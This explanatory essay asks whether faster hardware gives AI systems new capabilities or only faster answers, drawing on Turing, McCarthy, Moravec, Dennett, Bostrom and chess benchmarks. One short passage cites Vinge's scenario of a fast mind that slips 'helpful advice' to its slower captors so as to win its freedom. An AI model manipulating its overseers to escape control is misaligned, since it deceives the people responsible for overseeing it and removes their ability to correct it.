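# Does Faster Hardware Make Unsolved AI Problems Solvable, or Only Solve Solvable Ones Sooner?

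## What faster hardware changes, and what "infeasible" can mean

A speed-up means that the same program gives the same outputs in less time. Since the 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed about what speed-ups can do for their field. One view is that the hard part of AI is programming, so better hardware only gives earlier solutions to problems that somebody already knows how to solve. On this view, if nobody can write a program that understands a story, a machine a thousand times faster won't help. The rival view is that computing power determines what researchers can search, test, train and pay for, so enough of it amounts in practice to a new ability.

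Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, held an early form of the programming view. He thought that getting a machine to pass for a person in a typed conversation was mainly a programming problem. Parts of the computers of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than the nerve cells they corresponded to, and he thought they probably did not need to be any faster. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (2007) agreed in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, writing that the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, argued the opposite, using the analogy of flight: "With enough power anything will fly." He found that computers fell short of animal nervous systems by a factor of about a million, and blamed that gap for much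 of the field's disappointing progress.

### Operations, rates and running time

A program is a list of instructions. Turing described a digital computer as having three parts: a store that holds the data and the instructions, an executive unit that carries out individual operations such as adding two numbers, and a control that ensures the instructions are followed in the right order.

Compute is the amount of calculation that a job uses. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one basic piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is the rate at which a machine gets through them. (FLOP is like litres, FLOP/s like litres per minute.) A job of N operations on a machine that performs R operations per second takes

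T = N / R seconds,

and a machine k times faster takes T / k. Take a job of 10^15 operations. At 10^9 operations per second it runs for a million seconds, or eleven and a half days. A machine a thousand times faster finishes in about 17 minutes. It performs the same operations on the same numbers, so it arrives at the same output.

Programs that check a clock are an exception. A chess program with three minutes per move examines more positions on a faster machine, so it does a larger calculation and may choose a different move.

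Yeo (2025), a retrocomputing enthusiast, ran the same small language models on PCs spanning three decades. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The smallest model, with 260,000 parameters (the numbers that training sets), produced 2.08 tokens per second on a 486 PC from the 1990s and 927 on a desktop from 2024. This program gained only speed, by a factor of about 446, from thirty years of hardware improvements, since it writes the same simple stories on both machines. A 2004 laptop ran the model at 332 tokens per second, nearly twice the rate of two newer laptops from 2007 and 2008.

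### Any computer can imitate any other

Turing also explained why speed can look unimportant in principle. A digital computer can mimic any machine that moves in definite steps from one state to the next. It stores a description of the other machine's current state, looks up what that machine would do next, records the new state, and repeats. Each imitated step takes the computer several steps, sometimes thousands. The slowdown factor is the number of seconds the computer needs to imitate one second of a process.

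Speed aside, nobody has to design a new machine for each new kind of computation if an existing computer has enough storage and the right program. Turing considered the Manchester computer of 1950 in a sense equivalent to Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned in the nineteenth century but never completed, though the Engine would have been about 100 times slower. The course notes *Limits of Computing* give a more everyday example. If a manufacturer adds a new instruction to a chip, owners of the old chip can reproduce its effect in software, but their programs will take longer.

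Here, a new capability means success at a task that the old system would fail however long it ran. By this definition, no speed-up gives a program a new capability, because the old machine would have reached the same output given enough memory and time. The programming view is right about this, and the thought experiment of a brain simulated in slow motion rests on the same reasoning. The disagreement must therefore be about what happens when people use faster hardware to meet deadlines or to run different programs.

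### Serial speed, parallel speed and memory

"A thousand times faster" can refer to serial speed or parallel speed. Serial speed is how fast a computer runs a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Parallel speed is how many steps it can run at the same time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total calculation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack.

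Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer engineering, puts a number on this. If a fraction s of a job is serial, p processors speed up the whole job by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / p).

With a tenth of the work serial, 1,000 processors give a speed-up of 9.9, and no number of processors gives more than 10.

Language models do both parallel and serial work. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the hardware can process its tokens in parallel, but each new token of the reply depends on the ones before it. Reading the prompt therefore usually gains more from parallel hardware, which is why *Benchmarking llama.cpp on legacy hardware*, a set of timings on old PCs, lists the speeds of reading and generating separately. It is less certain how often serial work limits AI. Liu and colleagues rely on an unproven conjecture, which most theorists believe, that some problems solvable in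 reasonable time have no efficient parallel method. They also grant that a parallel method may handle most practical cases or give a good enough approximate answer.

Memory is another separate resource. Yeo's table has no result for a 15-million-parameter model on the 486. His program stores each parameter in four bytes and loads the whole model at once, so the model needs 60 megabytes of memory, and the 486 had only 32. A processor a hundred times faster with the same memory would presumably have had no result either.

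### Four reasons for calling a problem infeasible

People who call an AI problem infeasible may mean any of the following:

1. Undecidable: no procedure can exist that always gives the right answer.
2. Intractable: a procedure exists, but its cost grows too fast with the size of the problem.
3. Slow: somebody knows a procedure, and on today's machines it takes too long or costs too much.
4. Undiscovered: nobody knows a procedure.

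The standard example of an undecidable problem is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a checker could always do this correctly, a programmer could use it to write a program Q that takes any program P, checks whether P stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. Q runs forever if the checker outputs "stops", and stops if the checker outputs "runs forever". Now give Q its own text as input. Whatever the checker outputs about Q is wrong, so no such checker can exist, however fast the machine.

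Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. The proof turns a checker for any such property into a checker for stopping. Given any program, we can build a new one that first runs it and, if it finishes, behaves in a way that has the property. The new program has the property exactly when the old one stops. (This assumes that a program which never outputs anything lacks the property. If it has the property, the new program is instead built to behave in a way that lacks it.) *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AI, and Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that it follows that no program can take an arbitrary AI model and decide whether its outputs will always meet a given specification.

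The undecidability result applies to arbitrary AI systems. Melo and colleagues point out that developers can still build systems from parts with proven properties, or test each output as it appears and replace bad ones with a safe default. Undecidability also doesn't put machines below people, since McCarthy observed that people cannot guarantee an answer to every problem in these domains either.

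Melo and colleagues describe checking an ordinary neural network with a fixed-size input as decidable but intractable. The network always finishes, so somebody could in principle check it on every possible input, but an input of L bits requires 2^L checks. At 10^18 checks per second, 80 bits take two weeks. Faster hardware helps very little, because a machine a thousand times faster could cover only about 90 bits in the same time, and a colour picture 200 pixels square has nearly a million.

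Steep computational requirements do not rule out capable AI. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that inferring otherwise ignores extra resources and constant factors, and overlooks that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionately large return. As McCarthy observed, people often solve particular cases of computationally demanding problems much faster than the general algorithms guarantee. A problem is usually called "intractable" because guaranteeing an answer in every case would take too much computation, and a system may be able to do useful work without that guarantee.

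Faster hardware plainly solves problems that are only slow, as long as the running time, N / R, is within the deadline and the cost is within the budget. McCarthy estimated that beating a world chess champion by brute force and known rules of thumb would require examining 200 million positions per second. On a machine that examines 200,000, a three-minute search takes 50 hours, so an adequate program would still lose on time. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* estimates that a model with a billion parameters would produce 0.0093 tokens per second on a PC with 128 megabytes of memory, or 100 tokens in about three hours. The estimate combines a test of the part of the model that fits into memory with tests of how fast the disk can supply the rest. Sandberg (2018) gives weather forecasting as a case where speed makes possible what was impossible within a given time. A forecast for tomorrow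 is useless if it arrives next week, even if the computation was possible in principle.

McCarthy's 2007 example of a problem whose solution was still undiscovered was the board game Go, which programs played very badly despite considerable effort. He thought they lacked a mechanism people have for dividing a position into parts, analysing each and then working out how they interact. Running those programs faster would have produced bad moves sooner. Programs that learned the game through training have since beaten the best human players, so somebody did find a method, and finding it took a great deal of computation.

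### Level, speed and the search for methods

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, distinguishes the speed of a system's performance, meaning how quickly it does a task, from the level, meaning how difficult a task it can do. He borrows the terms from research on human intelligence. Faster hardware makes fixed software perform faster, he writes, and in many cases can also raise the level that a given algorithm attains. His example is deep learning, where faster chips let researchers train larger neural networks on larger data sets in a reasonable time, and so solve more difficult tasks.

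The two statements are compatible because they are about different software. A faster chip changes only the speed of a finished network. But running the same training procedure on a faster chip lets people produce a different, larger network, which may succeed where the smaller one would fail however long it ran. An old machine with enough memory could also have trained the larger network, but perhaps not within anyone's lifetime. Most of the confusion in the dispute seems to come from using "the same program" to mean both the finished network and the training procedure.

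Brundage adds that faster hardware also helps less directly, by letting researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. If one experiment takes 30 days, a laboratory can run twelve in a row in a year. On a machine a hundred times faster, each takes about seven hours, and the laboratory can run about 1,200. Moravec made the same point in 1976, when he wrote that more computing power would let researchers compare competing schemes by experiment.

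More experiments do not guarantee a discovery. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would necessarily reach human level even with a billion times the processing power, but he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. Their main disagreement was over whether brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. Moravec believed they were known but impractical, which would mean the problems were only slow to solve. McCarthy called this "simply false", which would mean the solutions were still undiscovered. The answer may also differ from task to task. Moravec's later essay *Ripples and Puddles* grants that the programming view can seem plausible for reasoning but calls it preposterous for sight and hearing, where the raw data alone would overwhelm the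 computers of the time.

Someone who has to judge whether a given increase in computing power will make an AI problem feasible can therefore ask, in this order:

1. If a process runs slower or faster and nothing else about it changes, what else changes in its results?
2. Does an existing machine already do the task with a known program, given enough time?
3. If it does, how fast does the cost grow with the size of the problem, and how much larger a problem will the faster machine handle?
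4. If nobody can write the program, can training find it, and with how much compute and data?
5. Once there is a trained model, what does it gain from running longer on each problem?
6. When will hardware, methods and money together produce a system that does human work in the time the work allows, at a price someone will pay?
7. How well did earlier forecasts that reasoned from computing power turn out?

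## A mind run slower or faster: what changes and what does not

Suppose a computer simulates one person's brain in enough detail to behave as she would, but takes 1,000 seconds to compute each second of brain activity. Somebody asks her what 17 times 23 is, and she says "391" after ten seconds. The simulation receives the same question, with the sound slowed 1,000-fold. It goes through the same states in the same order and gives the same answer, nearly three hours later. Nobody has yet simulated a whole human brain, but this thought experiment is useful because the two cases differ only in speed.

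### The argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (copy its internal processes closely enough to get roughly the same behaviour), and that an emulation would count as AI. The slow-brain argument also starts from the brain as a machine, and adds premises about time:

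1. What a brain does next depends only on its present state and its inputs.
2. A program can reproduce these changes of state closely enough that any differences don't affect the answers.
3. The program's results depend on the order of its steps, and not on how long each step takes.
4. The inputs arrive slowed down by the same factor as the simulation.
5. Therefore the simulation passes through the same states as the brain and reaches the same answers, whatever its clock speed.

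In symbols, if s(n) is the state after n steps, x(n) is the input at that point, and F is the rule for getting from one state to the next, then

s(n+1) = F(s(n), x(n)).

Two machines that start in the same state and receive the same inputs must be in the same state after one step, and therefore after every later step. The length of a step does not appear in F. It only determines when the machine reaches each state. If the brain reaches a state after t seconds, a simulation with a slowdown factor of k reaches the corresponding state after k × t seconds.

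Some philosophers reject the idea that a computer could copy a brain. Chalmers mentions Roger Penrose, who thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If Penrose is right, the simulation gives wrong answers at every clock speed, so his objection doesn't affect the question of what speed changes. John Searle objects that a simulation might behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, and behaviour is all that matters to someone who wants a task done.

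The premise about close copying requires less than it may seem to. Brains are noisy, and the same person might answer a hard question differently on two occasions, so the simulation only has to give an answer that she could well have given. The premise about the order of steps holds because the simulated brain uses no outside clock, and its internal rhythms slow down along with everything else in it.

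The problematic premise is that the inputs are slowed too. A written question will still be on the page in three hours, but slowing the sight of a ball in flight would mean recording the scene and replaying it slowly, and the ball would land before the replay finished.

### Dennett's objection

In *Fast Thinking* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to Searle, who held that running a program could never be enough to produce a mind. Dennett thought the right program could suffice if it ran fast enough. He wrote that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence because a creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to fend for itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

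Dennett compares two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one might be made of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can steer a body through the real world. For this reason, he says, we may call the fast machine "literally a mind" and withhold the term from the slow one. He thinks speed matters relative to the surroundings, and that no critical speed makes a mind appear. If every event that mattered to a creature happened a hundred times more slowly, the creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

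Dennett therefore accepts that the slow simulation reaches the same answers when its inputs slow down too, but he points out that the world doesn't slow down. He imagines someone defending Ronald Reagan's missile-defence project on the grounds that the right software could definitely be written, although it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything.

This is partly a dispute over the word "intelligent". Dennett grants that if AI is a science of the mind, a program too slow to use could still be a correct theory, and its slowness would matter little. The same slowness would be crushing for anyone who wanted to build a working robot, and someone judging feasibility is in the robot builder's position. The slow missile-defence computer has the capability, since it would find the right answer given enough time, but a customer has no reason to buy it because the answer would come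 too late.

Dennett also speculated that only organic brains might be fast enough. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, about 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the time. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, reaches about that rate, so on Sejnowski's estimate the gap in raw speed has closed. Dennett worried that the estimate might be far too low if molecules inside each neuron also do useful computation. He reported that the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás disagreed, because signals spread slowly inside the cell and would lose any time the fast molecules had saved. Dennett concluded that this line of argument is "inconclusive at best".

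### Tasks at a slowdown factor of 1,000

How much the slowness matters depends on the task:

| Task | Time at human speed | Time at a slowdown factor of 1,000 | Can the task wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for an obstacle | 0.5 seconds | 8 minutes | No |
| Replying to a question | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours | By letter, but not in conversation |
| Choosing a chess move | 3 minutes | 50 hours | By post, but not in a tournament |
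| Working through a proof | 8 hours | 11 months | Usually |
| Finishing a one-year project | 1 year | 1,000 years | Only if somebody still wants the result |

A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres during a human driver's half-second reaction, but would cover 15 kilometres during the simulation's reaction.

If a task takes a person t seconds and the answer is worthless after D seconds, the largest slowdown factor that still works is

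k = D / t.

A driver who has one second to react, and needs half of it, could be slowed by a factor of 2. Somebody who has a minute to give a ten-second reply could be slowed by 6. If the same reply may arrive by letter within a week, the limit rises to about 60,000. The question and the answer are identical in both cases, so "can a slow machine answer questions?" has no single answer until someone states the deadline. (It may also cost more than anyone will pay, which is a separate limit.)

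A mind run a thousand times slower than a human one would need a thousand years to finish a one-year project. No physical event would cut the project off, but few institutions last that long. A simulated newborn would need 18,000 years to grow up at this rate, so a slow mind would have to start as an adult to be useful.

Slowness also makes such a system harder to develop. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) considered whether people could build a human equivalent on hardware weaker than the brain by settling for an artificial being that was "literally slow". He called this far-fetched. He thought writing the software would probably involve many false starts and experiments, so success would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The slow simulation supports his view, since a developer who tests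 it on a ten-second question gets about three results in a working day, and most early results will presumably show that something is broken.

### Many slow copies do not make one fast mind

For some work, a thousand copies of the simulation, each running a thousand times slower than a person, can together match one person at full speed. If 1,000 letters arrive together and a person needs ten seconds to answer each, the copies finish them all in 2.8 hours, just as one person would. But each letter still takes a copy the full 2.8 hours to answer, because adding copies increases the number of answers per hour without making any copy faster.

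A thousand copies of a driver can't share the work of braking, because the driver has to see the obstacle before judging its distance, and judge the distance before pressing the pedal. Only one copy can work at a time on serial steps like these, while the other 999 wait.

Most projects mix serial and parallel work. A project that takes a human one year would take 1,000 years for one copy running 1,000 times slower. If a tenth of the work is serial, 1,000 such copies would still need about 101 years, by Amdahl's law. Even unlimited copies would need 100 years, because the serial tenth is about 36 days of human thought, and each of those days takes a slow copy 1,000 days.

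Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats large groups of minds as a separate type of intelligence, which he calls collective. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, compares one person running ten times faster with ten people at normal speed. The fast person can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the usual time, while ten people searching together finish only a little sooner than one person at normal speed. Groups also spend time communicating. Their members benefit from knowing different things and approaching a problem differently, but one fast person could also try different approaches in turn. Bostrom gave a simpler example in an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, where he wrote that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

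Science may be another case in which extra minds add little. In the discussion under the reading-group notes, one participant claimed that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. These counts are unpublished, and another participant explained the decline differently, suggesting that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. That would slow a single fast mind too, so the figures are little help in judging whether one faster mind would achieve more than many ordinary ones.

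### Moravec's robots

Mobile robots must react in time when they move among people, so they offer a practical test of Dennett's point. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, reports that for decades research robots relied on computers that ran at about one MIPS (a million instructions per second). A single camera image filled such a computer's memory, and serious analysis of it took hours. Around 1980 the Stanford Cart, which used stereoscopic vision to find its way around obstacles, took five hours to cover 30 metres.

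From about 1990, these projects had computers that ran at 10 MIPS, and their robots made flat maps of corridors as they drove. In the mid-1990s, at 100 MIPS, the best robots could find their way around offices, sometimes for days before they got lost. By 2000, at 1,000 MIPS, Moravec's laboratory was building dense three-dimensional maps of rooms.

Computing became cheaper throughout this period. Moravec argues that robots didn't improve earlier because AI laboratories kept using old machines in the 1970s and, in the 1980s, moved to smaller, cheaper ones that were no more powerful. This strengthens his case a little, because robots still performed poorly while prices fell and improved only when individual machines became more powerful.

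But the programs improved too. Moravec's group devised a better way to combine noisy sensor readings in the 1980s, and in 1992 found tricks that cut the computation needed for three-dimensional maps a hundredfold. With those tricks and 1,000 MIPS, the program processed slightly more than one camera glimpse per second. Without the tricks, or with them on a 10 MIPS computer, each glimpse would have taken over a minute and a half. The robots needed both faster computers and better programs to move at a useful pace, and Moravec made no comparison showing how much of the decade's progress came from each.

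The effect of extra speed also depends on how it is used. If calculation took up nearly all of the Cart's five hours, a computer a thousand times faster would have let the same program cover the 30 metres in 18 seconds, about walking pace, but with the same sparse map and the same mistakes. Moravec says that industrial customers rejected robots that failed after a month and wanted at least six months between errors. As a remedy, he proposed three-dimensional maps, which hold about a thousand times as much information as flat ones. Faster computers therefore helped robots meet their deadlines and also made it practical to run a more demanding program that might make fewer errors.

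### Running the mind faster

The same argument applies to speed-ups. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines a brain emulation running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times biological speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost frozen to such fast minds. At 10,000 times biological speed, a teacup that falls for half a second would seem to take about 80 minutes to land.

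But only the thinking gets faster. Imagine a plant breeder's project with one week of thought and 51 weeks of waiting for a crop to grow. At a million times human speed, the thought takes less than a second, but the project still takes 51 weeks. Slowing the breeder's thinking tenfold adds only nine weeks, for a total of 61. A mathematician would gain far more from faster thinking, because little of the work involves waiting.

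Bostrom calls a mind that does what people do, only much faster, a speed superintelligence. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, and need not be faster at other work. He explains the difference by comparing people with other animals. Vinge made a similar distinction in 1993 between "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind run fast, and "strong" superhumanity, which involves more than speed. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would "add up to any human insight."

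At a million times normal speed, the dog would live its thousand years in about nine hours, and at the end it would presumably still be unable to read. Vinge added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it fast. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) similarly points out that very fast arithmetical calculators have existed for decades, and nobody regards them as superintelligent. This is a good reason not to equate speed with intelligence, but it doesn't count against Bostrom's example, which starts from a mind that already has human abilities.

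Even Vinge's weak kind of superhumanity could matter a great deal in a contest. He describes a mind whose captors think a million times more slowly than it does, so that a year for the mind is 32 seconds for them. Over years of its own time, he argues, it could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

### Whether speed and quality are independent

Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed "with no other relevant changes" is not an increase in intelligence. For a finished program with a fixed memory, this follows from the slow-brain argument, since the fast and slow versions give the same outputs. A dog comes close to this case because, although it learns, it keeps no records and doesn't improve its own methods of thinking.

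People do both, so it is hard to speed a person up for long without changing other things too. Someone who thinks for a thousand years will learn things, invent methods and write them down. History shows how much this can add. People ten thousand years ago had brains much like ours, but we can predict eclipses and they could not, largely because the generations in between left us records and mathematics.

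Writing also matters because a person with enough paper can carry out any computer program by hand, one step at a time, even a program much more intelligent than she is. At one step per second, a program of 10^15 steps would take her 32 million years, or 32 years if she ran a million times faster. A dog cannot follow written instructions at any speed. In this sense, the difference between a dog and a person is larger than the difference between a person and any quality superintelligence that runs on a computer, because time and paper can make up only for the second difference.

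But this argument assumes she already has the program. If nobody has discovered it, she has to discover it herself, and nothing guarantees that a person would succeed, even in a million years. She could also carry out every step correctly without understanding what the program was doing, as a clerk might fill in a tax form.

Bostrom allows for the indirect route. *Superintelligence 5* explains that, in his terms, fast minds and qualitatively better minds differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each can do as it stands. They have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the other. Chalmers gives an example with numbers. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that every successor can do the same. The first design takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the total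 approaches

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

After ten designs and just under four years, the latest machine is 1,024 times faster and about 2.6 times more intelligent than the first. At constant speed, the same ten designs would have taken 20 years and produced the same gain in intelligence. Faster hardware brings that gain forward, but the gain exists only because each machine can design one more intelligent than itself. Without the 10% improvement in intelligence per design, the machines would become extremely fast but no more intelligent. Chalmers notes that physical limits would eventually stop the series, and it is also a strong assumption that each machine will keep finding another 10%.

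Speed and quality are therefore independent for a system that cannot change its own methods, but much harder to separate for one that can. Even so, a slower version of the second system would eventually make the same discoveries if it had the same records and its inputs were slowed to match.

### Serial speed in present language models

Real machines can't be sped up freely, as the mind in the thought experiment can. The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why a chip's clock speed is not the speed at which a language model thinks. Neurons typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while the clock in a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second. People sometimes conclude from this difference, wrongly in the case of language models, that AI systems think millions of times faster than people do.

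A language model produces each token by passing numbers through a series of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Most of the work in a layer consists of matrix multiplications, which combine large tables of numbers. On Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, a multiplication that uses the hardware efficiently takes at least about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers and two such multiplications per layer, one after the other, therefore needs

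200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

per token, or 50 tokens per second. The chip can work on many users' requests during those 20 milliseconds, but this does not help any one user's reply to arrive sooner. In the discussion under the post, its author estimates that 50 tokens per second is about 20 times as fast as a person types. For multiplying two large numbers, the computer's advantage is more than ten billion.

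A developer can give up efficiency for speed. According to the post, the shortest possible time for any matrix multiplication on the A100 is about 4.5 microseconds. If all 200 multiplications ran that fast, the model would produce about 1,100 tokens per second, about 400 times typing speed, but most of the chip's arithmetic capacity would be unused. That speed is still well short of Bostrom's factor of 10,000. A model with fewer layers would also be faster, but its answers would probably be worse.

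These figures apply only to one generation of chips. One commenter on the post pointed out that very large chips like those made by Cerebras have much shorter delays. Another, an engineer who works on AI hardware, claimed that a chip with a separate circuit for every connection in the network could run about a million times faster than the brain, using over 300,000 times more silicon than an H100 for a model the size of GPT-3.5. The post's author doubted this because signals can't cross such a large area of silicon faster than light. The engineer answered that designers would divide the work among thousands of smaller chips. But he expected nobody to build the machine, because slower systems shared by many users get more value out of the same silicon.

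## Checking whether a slow version already works

A slow machine with the right program reaches the same answers as a fast one, only later. So if an AI problem needs only faster hardware, a slow version of the solution should be possible now. The slow-run test checks any claim of this kind by determining whether a known program can already do the task on an existing machine, given enough time.

Suppose a company says its program will answer legal questions in one minute once computers are 1,000 times faster. Today's computer should then answer one question in 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. The company can run it overnight and show a lawyer the answer. If the answer is good, the program already works, and getting it down to one minute depends on hardware prices. If the answer is bad, a faster computer won't help, because it would give the same answer in a minute. If the company has no program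 to run, it has no clear basis for the figure of 1,000.

The test takes longer when the promised speed-up is larger. If the company had promised a speed-up of a million times instead of 1,000, one answer would take nearly two years. The test therefore works best on a small sample, such as one question, one picture or one chess move.

### Moravec's estimate and McCarthy's reply

In May 1976, Hans Moravec was working on computer vision at Stanford and had concluded that his field's computers were about a million times too slow. He compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. Moravec reasoned as follows:

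- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye's view as a picture of a million pixels.
- The brain's visual cortex is about 1,000 times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, so he assumed that each picture goes through about 1,000 operations.
- The eye handles about ten pictures per second.

This gives 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 whole-picture operations per second. One such operation is to subtract the average of the surrounding area from each pixel, which brings out fine detail. On a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, carefully hand-written code took the PDP-10 at least ten seconds to do this, or about 150 instructions per pixel. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times larger, so it would take 160 seconds. The PDP-10 was therefore too slow by a factor of

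10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

Moravec then lowered the factor to 100,000 because a computer might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

His essay also claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and that only the machines made them impractical. John McCarthy replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, he rejected the claim and used Moravec's own figures to show how somebody could prove it. A computer has to process ten pictures per second only if it must keep up with a moving scene. A single picture needs 1,000 operations of 160 seconds each:

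1,000 × 160 = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

McCarthy expected this to fall to 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours, on the KL-10, a newer model. He noted that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time, so a brute-force solution to vision "should be demonstrable". He also thought Moravec should have allowed more than a factor of 16 for skipping unnecessary operations. Even that factor would cut the time for one picture to under three hours on the PDP-10 and about half an hour on the KL-10.

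Nobody had a program that could study an ordinary photograph for 44 hours and then describe what was in it. Two years later, Moravec's own example of what vision programs could do was checking whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. His estimate gives the number of operations, but not which ones to apply or in what order.

Moravec also estimated the gap by comparing how fast the brain and the PDP-10 could produce new information. If the brain has 40 billion neurons and each can change state once per millisecond, it can produce at most 40 trillion bits per second. He put the extreme upper limit for the PDP-10 at 27 million, about 1.5 million times less. Nobody could have tested this estimate with a slow run, because it doesn't describe a program.

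McCarthy also wrote that animals' use of networks of neurons does not show that machines must use them, because evolution can't reach every possible design. He thought the computers of 1976 could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough.

### What the extra power was for

McCarthy's 44 hours assumed ideal conditions, because Moravec's 160 seconds applied to hand-written machine code with no other users on the computer. Moravec estimated that sharing the machine reduced each user's computing power about tenfold, which would stretch the time for a single picture to 18 days, and that a high-level language reduced it another tenfold, which would stretch the time to six months. An interpreter, which translates a program while running it, could bring the total loss to a factor of 1,000, and the time to five years. Researchers accepted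 the loss because they could write programs much faster in the less efficient languages.

They would also have needed many attempts. Suppose finding the right operations took 1,000 tries, with one picture per try. Even hand-written code running alone on the PDP-10 would have taken five years, while a machine a million times faster would have finished in under three minutes. If "known brute force solutions" means known ways of searching for a solution, Moravec's position is much easier to defend.

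This reading fits the rest of his essay. He complained that the shortage of computing power forced people to look for methods that needed little computation "even where there is no evidence that they exist". He thought researchers should get a computationally demanding method working before refining it, just as engineers learned most about lift and turbulence after they had some poor aeroplanes to study. Better computers would also run better programming tools, which would help build the next programs. He wrote that the early results would be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement".

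McCarthy conceded that the millionfold increase might well be part of the shortest path to AI, so on this reading the two men disagree about little. The slow-run test supports McCarthy's view that researchers did not yet have the programs, at least for vision. It cannot show how much computing power discovering the missing program would take, and when machines learned to recognise objects well, decades later, it was through training on far faster hardware.

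Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, repeated the claim about brute-force solutions unchanged, but also gave figures that made McCarthy's challenge easier to meet. The largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as the PDP-10 model used in his estimate, so one could have processed a picture in 27 minutes. They sold for around $10 million, compared with half a million for the PDP-10 when new, but a demonstration would have needed only half an hour on one.

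Moravec's better example was chess. In March 1977, a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as the computers previously used for chess. If a move took three minutes on the new machine, the same search would have taken an hour on an older one. Chess at that level passes the slow-run test because the program would have found the same moves on the older machine, though too slowly to enter the tournament.

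Three decades later, McCarthy still thought the computers of the 1970s had been fast enough. In his view, if a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match people at a task, its designers don't understand the mechanisms that would do it efficiently. He expected better understanding to lead to human-level chess programs that "do far less computation". Nobody could check this with a slow run in 2007, because those programs did not exist yet. Once somebody has written a better program, though, researchers can ask how it would have performed on older hardware.

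### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

Hippke ran this check for chess in a 2020 post on the online forum LessWrong, *Measuring hardware overhang*. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already powerful enough for a task but the programs are not yet good enough. Hippke compared against IBM's Deep Blue, which used 30 linked computers and 480 special chess chips to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

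Hippke used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs that search through positions without a neural network. He simulated older PCs by limiting how many positions it could examine, which has much the same effect as a slower processor when the thinking time is fixed. He played 10,000 games between Stockfish, slowed-down copies of it and a series of older programs with known ratings. He then used published speed tests to match each limit to old processors, with an estimated error of about 20%.

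A chess player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent scores about 75% on average. Stockfish 8 was rated around 3,400 when running at about 100,000 MIPS, and its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. An Intel 486 processor from 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS, so an ordinary desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him, if the program had existed.

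This supports McCarthy's view that better methods can replace much computation, though it doesn't show that these methods resemble human thinking. It gives less support to his claim about the computers of the 1970s. Hippke found that the modern program's advantage shrank on older machines. By his figures, the program would reach only about 1,900 Elo at 4 MIPS, roughly the level of a good club player. The PDP-10 ran at about 1 MIPS, so it would have needed about three and a half hours per move to examine as many positions as the 486 did in three minutes. At that pace it could perhaps have played chess at champion level, if the program fitted into its 1.2 megabytes of memory.

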